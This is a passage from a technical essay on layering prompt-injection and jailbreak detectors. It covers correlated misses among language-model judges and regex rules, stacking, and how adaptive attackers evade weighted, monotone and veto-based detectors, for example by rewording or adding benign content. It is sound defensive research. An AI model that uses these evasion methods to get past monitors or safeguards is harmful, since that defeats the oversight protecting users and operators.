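Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

p is each voter's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their scores within the class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Li and Hai measured an average ρ of about 0.6 between language models from different families on tasks such as fact-checking and code review. At that value, a majority vote among infinitely many voters who are each right 80% of the time would be wrong about 14% of the time.

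Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent voters:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula follows from the variance of an average of correlated votes, which, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows, levels off above zero however many voters there are. Kohli asked nine language models whether one sentence followed from another. With φ at 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent voters, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6.

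The panel was 72.0% accurate, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%. A simulation with independent errors predicted 94%. Part of this gap may come from the test itself, because Kohli treated the majority label of 100 people as the right answer, and those people often disagreed. The simulation accounted for this by dividing the questions into three levels of human disagreement. Even with ten levels, differences in difficulty explained only 13.5% of the gap.

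A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes the gap to correlated errors, but a vote that gives weak and strong models equal weight can score below the best model even when errors are independent.

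### Fitting the weights together

One remedy is to look for dependent features and drop or merge them. Langley and Sage (1994), in *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers*, proposed a version of naive Bayes that searches for a good subset of features. The choice of what to drop or merge should depend on accuracy on held-out data, not on which features are most correlated. In Domingos and Pazzani's artificial problem with six features, naive Bayes was 92.8% accurate. Merging the two most dependent features reduced this to 90.1%, while merging the two least dependent raised it to 96.9%.

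The more general remedy is to fit all the weights at once on labelled examples, as logistic regression does. Each weight then reflects what a signal adds to the others. Suppose the inputs are the log likelihood ratios from the five detectors that respond to one cue. Naive Bayes gives each a weight of 1, for a total of 5. A joint fit produces weights that total 1, which gives the correct risk of 0.4%.

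When the inputs are scores from trained detectors, this method is called *stacking*. David Wolpert proposed it in 1992, and *Stacked Regressions* (Breiman, 1996) showed how to choose the weights. The developer divides the training data into, say, ten parts, trains the detectors on nine and scores the tenth, then repeats this until every example has a score from detectors that weren't trained on it. A second model learns to combine these held-out scores. Without held-out scores, a detector that had memorized its training examples would look almost perfect and receive far too much weight.

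*Gate AI* (2026) describes an injection detector that combines several classifiers and uses held-out scores to set a single threshold. The detector reached an F1 of 97.4% at a 1% false-positive rate on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. Its developers claim that it inherits none of its components' blind spots, but this can be true only of blind spots the components don't share. The held-out samples also seem to come from the same benchmarks as the training samples, so the result may not carry over to other traffic.

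Accounting for correlation may matter less than accounting for how serious each mistake is. Li and Hai chose how many votes a committee of language models should need to approve an item. Majority voting gave an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the number based on the models' error rates and the seriousness of each mistake, as if errors were independent, lowered the loss to 52.50. Also accounting for correlations lowered it only slightly more, to 50.77. But they adjusted only the number of votes required and gave every model an equal vote, so fitting separate weights might reduce the loss further.

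### Unstable weights

Joint fitting works badly when signals are near-duplicates. If two detectors always return the same score, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit the training data as well as weights of 3 and −2. If the scores differ slightly, the learned weights depend on accidents of the sample. In linear regression with two features, a correlation of r between them multiplies the variance of each weight by 1/(1 − r²). That factor is about 1.3 when r is 0.5 and about 50 when r is 0.99.

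Bad weights cause errors only when the two signals differ. If the weights are 3 and −2, and the second detector responds to a cue with a likelihood ratio of 4 while the first gives a ratio of 1, the combined score is −2 × log 4. An alarm from a working detector then reduces the estimated odds of an attack by a factor of 16.

In *Combining Neural Network Regression Estimates with Regularized Linear Weights*, Merz and Pazzani (1996) measured the effect by combining 10 or 50 neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The table shows the average error on new data, and the units differ by dataset.

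| Method | Body fat: 10 networks | Body fat: 50 | Computer speed: 10 | Computer speed: 50 | Housing: 10 | Housing: 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.03 | 1.04 | 38.6 | 38.6 | 2.79 | 2.77 |
| Linear regression | 1.02 | 3.09 | 44.9 | 238.0 | 2.72 | 6.44 |
| Ridge regression | 1.02 | 0.83 | 44.8 | 191.0 | 2.72 | 2.55 |
| Principal components | 0.99 | 0.79 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 2.70 | 2.56 |

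Ordinary linear regression's error more than doubled on every dataset when the number of networks rose from 10 to 50, even though it had more information. Equal weights were hardly affected, which supports Dawes's case for them. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, solved the problem on two datasets but not on the third. The most reliable method replaced the networks' predictions with a few uncorrelated combinations of them, and used held-out data to decide how many to keep. Detectors from different developers are probably less alike than these networks, so the instability should be milder when combining them.

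Breiman's solution was to forbid negative weights. This works for detector scores, since a higher score should not make an input look safer. It works less well for raw features because some, such as a trusted source, are evidence that an input is harmless.

### New traffic and shared misses

Stable weights may still be wrong for another agent. Suppose two detectors give nearly duplicate signals on an email agent's traffic, so each gets a weight of 0.5. On a coding agent's traffic, they might respond to different things and be conditionally independent. If both raise an alarm there, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, the email agent's weights give a combined ratio of 8 when it should be 64. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the estimated risk is 0.8% when the true risk is 6%, so an agent with a 1% threshold lets the input through. Copying the coding agent's weights to the email agent would cause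 false alarms instead.

The quality of each signal can also change. Akinrele and Gowda found that the best detector on one test set was not the best on another. A developer can refit the weights on the new agent's traffic, but that requires labelled attacks, which are rarely available for a new agent.

If an attack gets exactly the same scores as ordinary benign outputs, no formula based on those scores can separate them, and blocking the attack means blocking the benign outputs too. In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli tried weighting the models by accuracy and by estimated error patterns, which closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.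 If the errors of deployed detectors overlap as much as those of these models, a developer would gain more from adding one detector that responds to something different than from improving the weights on the existing ones.

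## Detectors that miss the same attacks

A second detector reduces misses only if it catches attacks that the first one lets through. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, together they might miss anywhere from 0% to 10% of them, depending on how much their misses overlap. Developers who multiply the two rates and expect to miss 1% are assuming that the detectors' misses are independent.

### The joint miss rate

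Suppose the system blocks an input when either detector flags it, so an attack gets through only if both miss it. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between the detectors' misses among attacks, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The joint miss rate is:

joint miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This is exact. The covariance of two 0-or-1 variables is the probability that both are 1, minus the product of their separate probabilities of being 1. It also equals their correlation times their standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

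If both detectors miss 10.5% of attacks and the correlation is 0.436, then:

0.105² + 0.436 × 0.105 × 0.895 ≈ 0.011 + 0.041 = 0.052

Together, the two detectors miss 5.2% of attacks, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The second detector catches 89.5% of all attacks but only about half of those the first one missed. It may still be worth running, since it halves the number of successful attacks.

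The correlation between two detectors' misses can be misleading when their miss rates are far apart. Suppose one detector misses 1% of attacks, another misses 50%, and the weaker one misses every attack the stronger one misses. The weaker detector adds nothing, yet the correlation is only 0.10, the highest value these two rates allow. The number of attacks that both detectors miss is a safer guide.

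But overlap also reduces false alarms. When either detector can block an input, the pair's false-positive rate is the sum of the two rates minus the share of benign inputs that both flag. Two detectors with false-positive rates of 1% flag 1.99% of benign inputs if their false alarms are independent, but only 1% if they flag the same inputs. The agent in the earlier example, which reads 9,990 benign outputs, would get about 199 false alarms in the first case and 100 in the second.

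The best pair of detectors would therefore wrongly flag the same benign inputs but miss different attacks. A developer should also compare any pair with the better detector alone, with its threshold lowered until its false-positive rate matches the pair's. Otherwise the pair may look better only because it flags more inputs.

### The origin of the problem in software engineering

Engineers once hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In their calculations, they assumed that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether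 to launch an interceptor against a missile.

Over a million random test cases, 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed.

The students had worked separately, but every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had traced by then involved programs from both universities. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, that people share misconceptions, and that ordinary testing may remove unusual faults more easily than common ones.

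They concluded that redundancy may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. The experiment covered one small application, so it cannot show how large the shortfall is elsewhere. Detectors from different companies are similar to the students' programs because separate developers have built them for the same task.

### Rules and language-model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often detectors miss the same attacks. The detectors check an agent's proposed actions, such as shell commands, and Yang assumed that an attacker already controls the agent. Of the 1,119 labelled actions in the test, a detector should block 560, allow 379 and only warn about 180. Yang left the 180 warning cases out of both error rates.

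One detector applied 174 regular-expression rules to the action's text. The other four were *judges*, general-purpose language models that read the action and return a verdict. The judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. No attacker adapted the actions to the detectors.

The calculation above uses figures for Haiku and Opus. Each missed 59 of the 560 attacks, and both missed the same 29. (The exact counts give a correlation of 0.432, and the 0.436 comes from rounded miss rates.)

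Yang converts such results into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*, the number of independent detectors that would produce the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two detectors is √(p₁p₂). Two independent detectors have a joint miss rate of g², so n is 2. Two detectors that miss exactly the same attacks have a joint miss rate of g, so n is 1. For Haiku and Opus, n is ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054), or 1.32.

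Any detector could also return "review", which sends the action to a human. In the counts for Haiku and Opus, a review is a catch. The table below uses Yang's stricter definition, in which a review is a miss because the detector itself did not stop the action. The expected numbers are calculated from each detector's individual misses.

| Pair | Joint misses expected if independent | Joint misses observed | Equivalent layers |
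|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 11.7 | 53 | 1.22 |
| Haiku and Opus | 8.3 | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 10.5 | 32 | 1.44 |
| Rules and Haiku | 10.6 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 14.9 | 14 | 2.03 |
| Rules and Opus | 8.5 | 7 | 2.09 |

Each of the six pairs of judges was equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65. The rules combined with one judge were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. These numbers are not comparable with Kohli's 2.2 effective voters among nine models, because Kohli's formula uses the average correlation between errors, while Yang's uses the rate at which all detectors miss the same attack.

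Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a DeepSeek model on two of the three collections of actions, and pairing it with each of the other four judges was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers. DeepSeek even shared false alarms with the rules. Each flagged 17 of 246 benign actions, including 6 that both flagged, so a system using both would have raised 28 false alarms, compared with about 33 if their false alarms were independent.

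### What a detector adds to the others

The three Claude judges together missed 32 attacks. Adding GPT-5.5 would have caught 13 of them, while adding the rules would have caught 28. Yet GPT-5.5 missed only 9.8% of attacks on its own, compared with 13.9% for the rules. A developer who chose the fourth detector by its individual miss rate would therefore have picked GPT-5.5 and caught 15 fewer attacks.

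Improving one detector may also fail to improve the whole system. Yang tried adding a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the pack caught none of the attacks that any set of three judges had missed. Nearly all of its new catches came from one collection, and all four judges had already caught all of those.

This result comes from a single rule pack, so it does not show that better rules are generally redundant. But it reveals a limitation of the equivalent-layer count, which measures joint misses relative to individual ones. In that collection, the pack reduced the count for the rules and Haiku from 1.76 to 1.56 because the rules missed fewer attacks individually, although the pair's joint misses stayed the same. For a developer who wants to know how many attacks get through, the joint miss rate is the better measure.

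A very weak detector can still help a little. A list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the attacks, but it caught two or three of the attacks that each set of three judges missed. The full rule layer caught 17 to 28 of them, so being different from the judges was not enough to make the list very useful.

How reviews are counted also affects the comparison. GPT-5.5 flagged 47 of the 560 attacks for review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if every review counts as a catch and 9.8% if none does. Yang found that this choice reversed five conclusions, and in each case GPT-5.5 looked better when reviews counted as catches. Counting them that way makes sense only if a human examines the actions and rejects the dangerous ones.

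The difference between rules and judges remained when the models changed. During the main test, an older version of Opus answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang had sent to the newer one. Yang later repeated the test with fixed, mostly older versions of Claude models. Individual results changed a good deal; with reviews counted as catches, Sonnet missed 21 attacks instead of 95. But under the stricter definition, pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18.

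### Weaker results on unfamiliar actions

The 560 attacks came from three collections, all from the project that built the rules. Its developers had tuned the rules on one collection and added more after finding gaps with a second. The rules missed about 6% of attacks in those two collections, but 46 of 87 (52.9%) in the third, which covers areas such as cloud credentials and software supply chains.

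A detector that misses about half of all attacks also misses about half of the attacks its partner misses, even if the two are independent. In Yang's comparisons, the rules combined with one judge beat a pair of judges in all 12 cases on the collection where the developers had patched the rules, but in only one of 12 on the third collection.

The equivalent-layer count is also harder to interpret when miss rates differ this much. If one detector misses 5% of attacks and another misses 50%, the count is 1.62 even when the weaker detector misses everything the stronger one misses. Yang calls this minimum the floor and reports it alongside each count. In the third collection, the rules paired with one judge counted as 1.75 to 2.05 layers, but the floors for these pairs were 1.54 to 1.73. Pairs of judges counted as 1.26 to 1.62 layers, with floors of 1.07 to 1.31. Eighty-seven attacks are too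 few to establish that the rules overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other.

Pooling the three collections probably makes the rules look more independent than they are. The rules did worst on the third collection, where the Claude judges did better than elsewhere, so mixing the collections creates a negative association between the rules' misses and those judges' misses. This can hide a positive association within a single collection. In the largest collection, with 344 attacks, the rules paired with one judge were worth 1.66 to 1.82 layers, which is less than the pooled range but more than the 1.24 to 1.46 for pairs of judges.

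The result was weaker still on another team's collection of 558 risky shell scripts. Every detector missed most of them. The rules missed 431, and the judges missed between 336 and 407 each. On a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (independence), the rules paired with one judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19.

Yang concludes that the tests found no correlation between the rules and the judges on the pooled data, but there are too few joint misses to establish independence. Both the rules and Opus missed 7 attacks, which is consistent with a true joint miss rate between about 0.5% and 2.6%. The evidence supports adding rules to a language-model judge more strongly than it supports adding another judge, provided that the rules cover the actions the agent takes.

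### Seven safeguards and three different questions

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied *jailbreaks*, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. They used 100 harmful requests on two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and ran automated searches for prompts that would get past each safeguard.

The seven safeguards were quite varied. One filtered text by its probability, one used a simple statistic for unusual tokens, and one, called the guard, was a separate language model trained to classify harmful content. Two were classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations. Another added an instruction encouraging refusal, and the last ran the model on several altered copies of the prompt and used the majority response.

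Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people confuse three questions when they ask whether safeguards fail together:

- **Shared vulnerability:** do the same harmful requests succeed against both safeguards when the attacker prepares a separate prompt for each?
- **Joint misses:** do both safeguards miss the same prompt?
- **Remaining risk:** how often does an attack on the whole assembled system succeed?

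The joint-miss formula covers only cases where two safeguards miss the same prompt. For each of 100 requests, an attacker might find one prompt that gets past the first safeguard and a different prompt that gets past the second, with each prompt caught by the other safeguard. Both safeguards would then be vulnerable on all 100 requests, yet they would have no joint misses.

#### The baseline without any safeguard

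Alotaibi and Ahmed measured shared vulnerability on Vicuna by correlating the lists of requests that succeeded against each safeguard. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. By themselves, these figures suggest the safeguards have much the same weaknesses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the same search repeatedly against Vicuna with no safeguard. The lists of successful requests from different runs had an average correlation of 0.620. The highest correlation for a pair of safeguards was 0.026 above this baseline, while the baseline varied by 0.094 between pairs of runs. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any pair of safeguards shares weaknesses beyond what the requests and the search produce. It also doesn't show that the safeguards are independent, since a correlation near 0.6 is far from zero.

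Some requests are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A statistical model that gave each request its own difficulty explained 83% of the correlation. On Llama 2, the adjustment explained only 34%. The search succeeded on about 15% of requests on Llama 2, compared with 74% on Vicuna, and the Llama 2 baseline was too unstable for a useful comparison.

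#### The same prompt and the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested all seven safeguards on the same 800 prompts from the searches. Two of them had a correlation of exactly 1 on Vicuna because neither blocked any prompts. Each would also have had a correlation of 1 with the unprotected system. A high correlation between detectors may therefore mean only that both are inactive at their current thresholds. Comparing each detector with the unprotected system shows whether this is the case.

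A high block rate can also be misleading. On Llama 2, one activation-based classifier blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Gupta and Tembey's results on failed and successful injections, described earlier, point to the same problem with counting every blocked attack equally.

Alotaibi and Ahmed left the guard out of the assembled system because it blocked nearly everything in the main search, which hid what the other six safeguards contributed. They predicted the remaining risk by counting the requests on which all six had failed when tested separately. On Vicuna, the best single safeguard of the six let through 64.7% of attacks. The assembled system was predicted to let through 47.3% but let through 57.3%, less than half the predicted improvement.

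The prediction for benign prompts was also too optimistic. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the benign prompts were refused by at least one of them. The assembled system refused 83%, slightly more than the 81% expected if the safeguards refused independently. Of the 100 prompts, the system refused 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the safeguards. Two of them change the model's instructions or the prompt, so the others process different input than they did in the separate tests. The joint-miss formula doesn't cover this case. Detectors that only return a verdict should avoid the problem, but a system that deletes a suspicious passage before the next detector runs could create the same kind of interaction.

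The results also depend on the attack. The guard let through 3% of attacks in the main search but 19% in a different automated search that tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. The study covers only jailbreaks on two small models, so its exact rates are weak evidence about injections against current agents. Its baseline and its test of the assembled system would be useful for any set of detectors.

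### Why detectors miss the same attacks

Detectors may miss the same attacks because they process the same text, were trained on similar data, or use the same underlying model. Some attacks may also be hard for any detector to catch.

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that monitors checking payments failed together when they read the same forged source, even when they used different model families. But detectors that read the same text can still make different errors. Yang's rules and judges both read the proposed action, yet the rules' misses overlapped with the judges' much less than two judges' misses overlapped with each other.

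Similar training data could explain why judges from different companies overlap so much. Language models learn from large amounts of public text and may pick up the same ideas of what an attack looks like. Kohli's test in which nine models compared pairs of sentences suggests a shared bias of this general kind. When all nine were wrong, 51% of the errors were answers of "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of the questions. The test does not show that similar training data caused this bias.

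When several detectors use the same model's activations or outputs, that shared base model is a plausible reason they miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected it to explain their results, since all the safeguards protected the same model. They could not test this properly because they would have had to change the underlying model while keeping everything else fixed. Yang's DeepSeek results suggest that detectors' misses can overlap strongly even without a shared base model.

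#### Hard cases can be enough

Detectors may also fail together with no common design or training at all, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for separately written programs. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, and let p be the average of θ(x) over all inputs. If two programs are chosen independently, the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives:

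joint failure = p² + variance of θ(x)

The variance is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard. Otherwise, the two programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

The effect can be as large as the one Yang observed. Suppose detectors always catch 79% of attacks and miss each of the other 21% half the time, with independent errors on each attack. Each detector then misses 10.5% of attacks, and two detectors both miss 5.25% (0.21 × 0.5²). Haiku and Opus had almost exactly these rates, so their overlap is consistent with hard cases alone, although this does not prove that hard cases caused it.

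The same reasoning suggests that rules and judges might complement each other. If different attacks are hard for two kinds of detector, the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between an attack's difficulty for one kind and its difficulty for the other. That covariance can be close to zero, or negative if attacks that are hard for one kind tend to be easy for the other. For example, a regular expression may catch a dangerous command that a judge rates as reasonable in context, and the judge may catch a command that no pattern covers.

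#### Separating difficulty from a shared weakness

Researchers need a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the detectors being compared to find out how much of the overlap comes from hard cases. Yang scored each attack by how many of the other detectors missed it. When the score used only the two remaining judges, difficulty explained 54% or 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang counted reviews. Adding the rules to the score reduced these shares to 32% and 48%. The data do not show which measure is right.

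When difficulty is measured using other judges, a weakness they share can look like difficulty. If all the judges learned the same mistaken idea from similar training data, they will all miss the same attacks, and this measure will classify those attacks as hard. Alotaibi and Ahmed's measure has a related problem. It depends on how easily the unprotected model answers each request, so it can combine the difficulty of the request with weaknesses that the model shares with the safeguards.

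Kohli measures difficulty by human disagreement, which does not depend on the models. It explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel and independent voters on any of Kohli's three datasets. But questions that divide people are not necessarily hard for language models, so this measure may miss difficulty that matters. The studies also use different tasks, so the shares they report are not directly comparable.

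Yang also tested whether disguised commands cause judges to fail together. Among attacks of similar difficulty, disguised commands tended to get past both judges less often than other attacks did. Some of these comparisons included three or fewer joint misses, so they can rule out only a strong tendency for disguise to make joint misses more common.

A better experiment would change one possible cause at a time. For example, researchers could train some detectors from the same base model on different data and others from different base models on the same data, then test them all on the same attacks. They could then repeat the test, letting some detectors read the user's request or an independent record as well as the suspicious text.

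A developer can choose between two existing detectors by counting how many of the current system's missed attacks each one catches, without knowing why detectors miss the same attacks. The cause matters more when deciding what to build next. If the detectors fail because they all use the same text, a new source of evidence could help, but another model trained on that text probably would not.

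## Attackers who choose which features to change

Yang measured joint misses on a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive attacker keeps changing an input until it gets through. A common argument for joint classifiers is that they make this harder because the attacker has to change many features. Whether they do depends on how the classifier weights the features and how many of them a single change affects.

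### The cost of evasion

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of the cues in an input and flags the input if the total is at least 5. An attack contains ten cues with a total weight of 10.5, so the attacker has to remove cues worth more than 5.5.

If one cue weighs 6 and the other nine weigh 0.5 each, removing the heavy cue is enough to evade the detector, because the rest add up to only 4.5. The detector is then as easy to evade as a single rule, despite having ten cues. If every cue weighs 1.05, removing five leaves 5.25, so the attacker has to remove six. No other weights with the same total of 10.5 could require more than six removals, because the six heaviest cues always carry at least six tenths of the total, and removing them leaves at most 4.2.

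This count treats all cues as equally hard to remove. If removing cue j costs cⱼ and the cue weighs wⱼ, the *evasion cost* is the cheapest way to get below the threshold:

evasion cost = minimum of Σcⱼ over all sets of cues with Σwⱼ > 5.5

Equal weights can be the worse choice when the attacker cannot remove the cue that weighs 6. Removing the other nine cues still leaves a score of 6, so the attack never gets through.

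A more serious objection is that one change can remove several cues. If six of the ten equal cues depend on wording, a single rewrite removes all six and leaves a score of 4.2. The attacker has made only one change, as with the uneven weights. The attacks that evaded prompt-shield's synonym detector were rewritten in this way, and a language model can rewrite a paragraph in seconds.

A developer can respond by dividing the weight among the kinds of change an attacker would have to make, instead of among individual cues. If the six wording cues weigh 0.75 each and the other four weigh 1.5 each, the total is still 10.5, but an attack rewritten to remove all the wording cues still scores 6. The attacker also has to change something else, such as the source of the text. The drawback is that these weights are no longer the best for separating unaltered attacks from benign inputs.

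### The game between spammer and filter

Research on this problem began with spam. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described classification as a game in which the adversary loses utility for each feature it changes and gains utility when a malicious input passes. The adversary looks for the set of changes that gets the input under the threshold with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain. Spammers also limit their changes because the email must still sell the product.

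Dalvi and colleagues tested a naive Bayes filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the unmodified spam messages. It missed all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the spammer could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms.

They then built a filter that accounts for the disguise. For each message, the filter works out which spam messages a cost-minimizing spammer would have changed into that message, and includes their probabilities when calculating how likely the message is to be spam. The new filter missed 93 messages when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms.

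These are best-case results, because the filter was given the spammer's cost function and the spammer assumed that the filter was still ordinary naive Bayes. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides adapt over many rounds of adding words, the game never settled. If words looked innocent in one round, the spammer added them to the next round's spam, which made them suspicious. The spammer then dropped them, and they looked innocent again.

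### Spreading the weights

Globerson and Roweis (2006) argued that a classifier should not give too much weight to any single feature. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, applied the same idea to spam filters, since a spammer can often guess which words most strongly indicate spam and will change those first. One of their methods trains several linear classifiers on random subsets of the features and averages the weights. When a subset lacks one of these words, the classifier trained on it gives more weight to weaker words.

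Combining classifiers was already a standard way to improve accuracy, and some researchers argued that it should also improve security, because an attacker would have to evade more than one. Tests on a public collection of 75,419 emails from 2007 only partly supported this. Filters with more even weights usually withstood more changes, but no way of combining classifiers worked best in every case. Giving each classifier a random subset of features helped most with SpamAssassin, a filter that adds up the results of several hundred tests. For filters that read the words directly, giving each classifier a random sample of the training emails worked better.

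How much a spammer knew about a word-based filter's weights seems to have mattered more than how evenly those weights were spread. A spammer who knew the weights exactly could cut the filter's performance score to 80% of the maximum by changing fewer than 20 words. One with a rough idea of them needed more than 60 changes, and one who chose words at random needed more than 400. With enough changes, a spammer who knew the weights could get all the spam through.

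### How reassuring features offset alarming ones

If some features in a weighted sum have negative weights, an attacker can lower the score by adding text that contains them. Suppose phrases typical of routine business mail weigh −1 each. Adding six of them to the attack that scores 10.5 lowers its score to 4.5, even though all ten alarming cues remain. A single rule that blocks a certain phrase doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks any text containing the phrase, however much innocent text surrounds it.

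In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) show that many neural networks have the same weakness. When the input is a list of features that are present or absent, the network's first layer adds up learned values for the features present, so innocent features can cancel malicious ones. They tested detectors of Android malware by adding up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps to each malicious app. Randomly chosen fragments disguised about half of the malware that DeepDrebin, a small neural network, had detected, and an attacker with full knowledge of the network succeeded every time.

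A developer can guard against offsetting by writing a condition by hand, but a learned classifier needs a more general constraint. Akinrele and Gowda, for example, let a mention of research or teaching lower the score only when nothing else in the prompt was suspicious.

### Monotone classifiers

A classifier is *monotone* if adding content can never lower its score:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ contains everything in x

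A weighted sum of the cues present is monotone if no weight is negative. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained malware and spam detectors under this constraint. Benign examples still help set the threshold, but nothing in a file can lower its score. Attacks that only added content almost never succeeded against the malware detectors and never succeeded against the spam filter.

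The constraint has to hold for the whole classifier. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that later attacks still evaded MalConv, one of the networks Fleshman and colleagues had constrained, because the layer that converts a file's bytes into numbers kept the network from being monotone. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only DeepDrebin's last layer, the strongest attack still succeeded every time, and F1 fell from 37.5% to 17.5%.

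Even a correctly built monotone classifier usually detects less than an ordinary one. The malware detector in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018) caught 62% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate, about 13% less than an ordinary classifier. Herzog and colleagues compared four kinds of detector with and without the monotonicity constraint, over 30 months of new apps, and their strongest attack never evaded a monotone detector.

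| Detector | F1 without the constraint | Detected malware that then evaded it | F1 when monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5% | 100% | 23.6% |
| Decision trees | 38.1% | 100% | 23.9% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 100% | 13.1% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 96.5% | 38.4% |

MalSets, the paper's own design, loses the smallest share of its F1 when constrained to be monotone. It computes a set of values for each feature and keeps the highest of each across all features, whereas DeepDrebin adds them up. Extra features can never lower these maximums, so only the last step needs non-negative weights. MalSets also reads feature names as text and can therefore use features that never appeared in training. Monotone MalSets scored slightly higher than unconstrained DeepDrebin, so better features can make up for the F1 lost to the constraint.

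Features matter this much because if a harmless app has all the features of a piece of malware, a monotone detector must score the app at least as high as the malware. Herzog and colleagues found this overlap for 32% of the malware when they used a fixed list of 10,000 features, and for 3% when they used every available feature.

An injection detector that is monotone in the text has a similar problem with security articles. An article that quotes an attack contains everything in the attack, so a detector that flags the attack must also flag the article. However, monotonicity is needed only for features that an attacker can alter. The detector can safely lower its score when the user asked for the action, because the author of a web page can't control the user's request.

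The choice of features can also undermine a monotone classifier. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that adding content to a file can lower any feature that measures a proportion. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples that each detector had caught. With a standard feature set that includes proportions, monotone decision trees withstood all eight attacks on only 73.5% of the samples. With 40 features chosen to be hard for an attacker to reduce, they withstood all eight on every sample, but their AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.76.

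In text, too, an attacker can lower the share of suspicious words by adding ordinary ones, but this does not reduce the number of suspicious words. Adding ordinary passages to a page likewise lowers the score from a detector that averages over passages, but not from one that takes the highest passage score. Taking the highest score causes more false alarms on long pages, though, just as tasks with many outputs have more false alarms than tasks with few.

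A monotone classifier gives no protection against an attacker who removes malicious features, which Microsoft describes as the only way left to evade such a model. Removing them is hard in malware, which has to keep working, but much easier in an injection, which the attacker can reword completely. The constraint would therefore probably help an injection detector less than the malware results suggest.

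### Vetoes

A simpler remedy is a *veto*, a rule that blocks an input whatever the classifier's score. It works like a feature with a weight so large that no combination of features that lower the score can offset it. A call to one of prompt-shield's decoy tools would make a good veto, and so would many structural rules.

The drawback of a veto is that each of its false alarms becomes a false alarm of the whole system. In the earlier two-cue example, a veto on any instruction addressed to the assistant would raise the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 10.5%. Vetoes should therefore be few and should almost never raise false alarms. Prompt-shield comes close to giving every detector a veto, because no detector can lower the combined score.

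An exemption lets an input through whatever its score, so an attacker who meets its condition doesn't need to change any other feature. For example, if a detector never checks messages from the user's contacts, an attacker can get past it by taking over one contact's account.

### Cheap and costly features

Evasion cost depends mostly on which features the detector uses.

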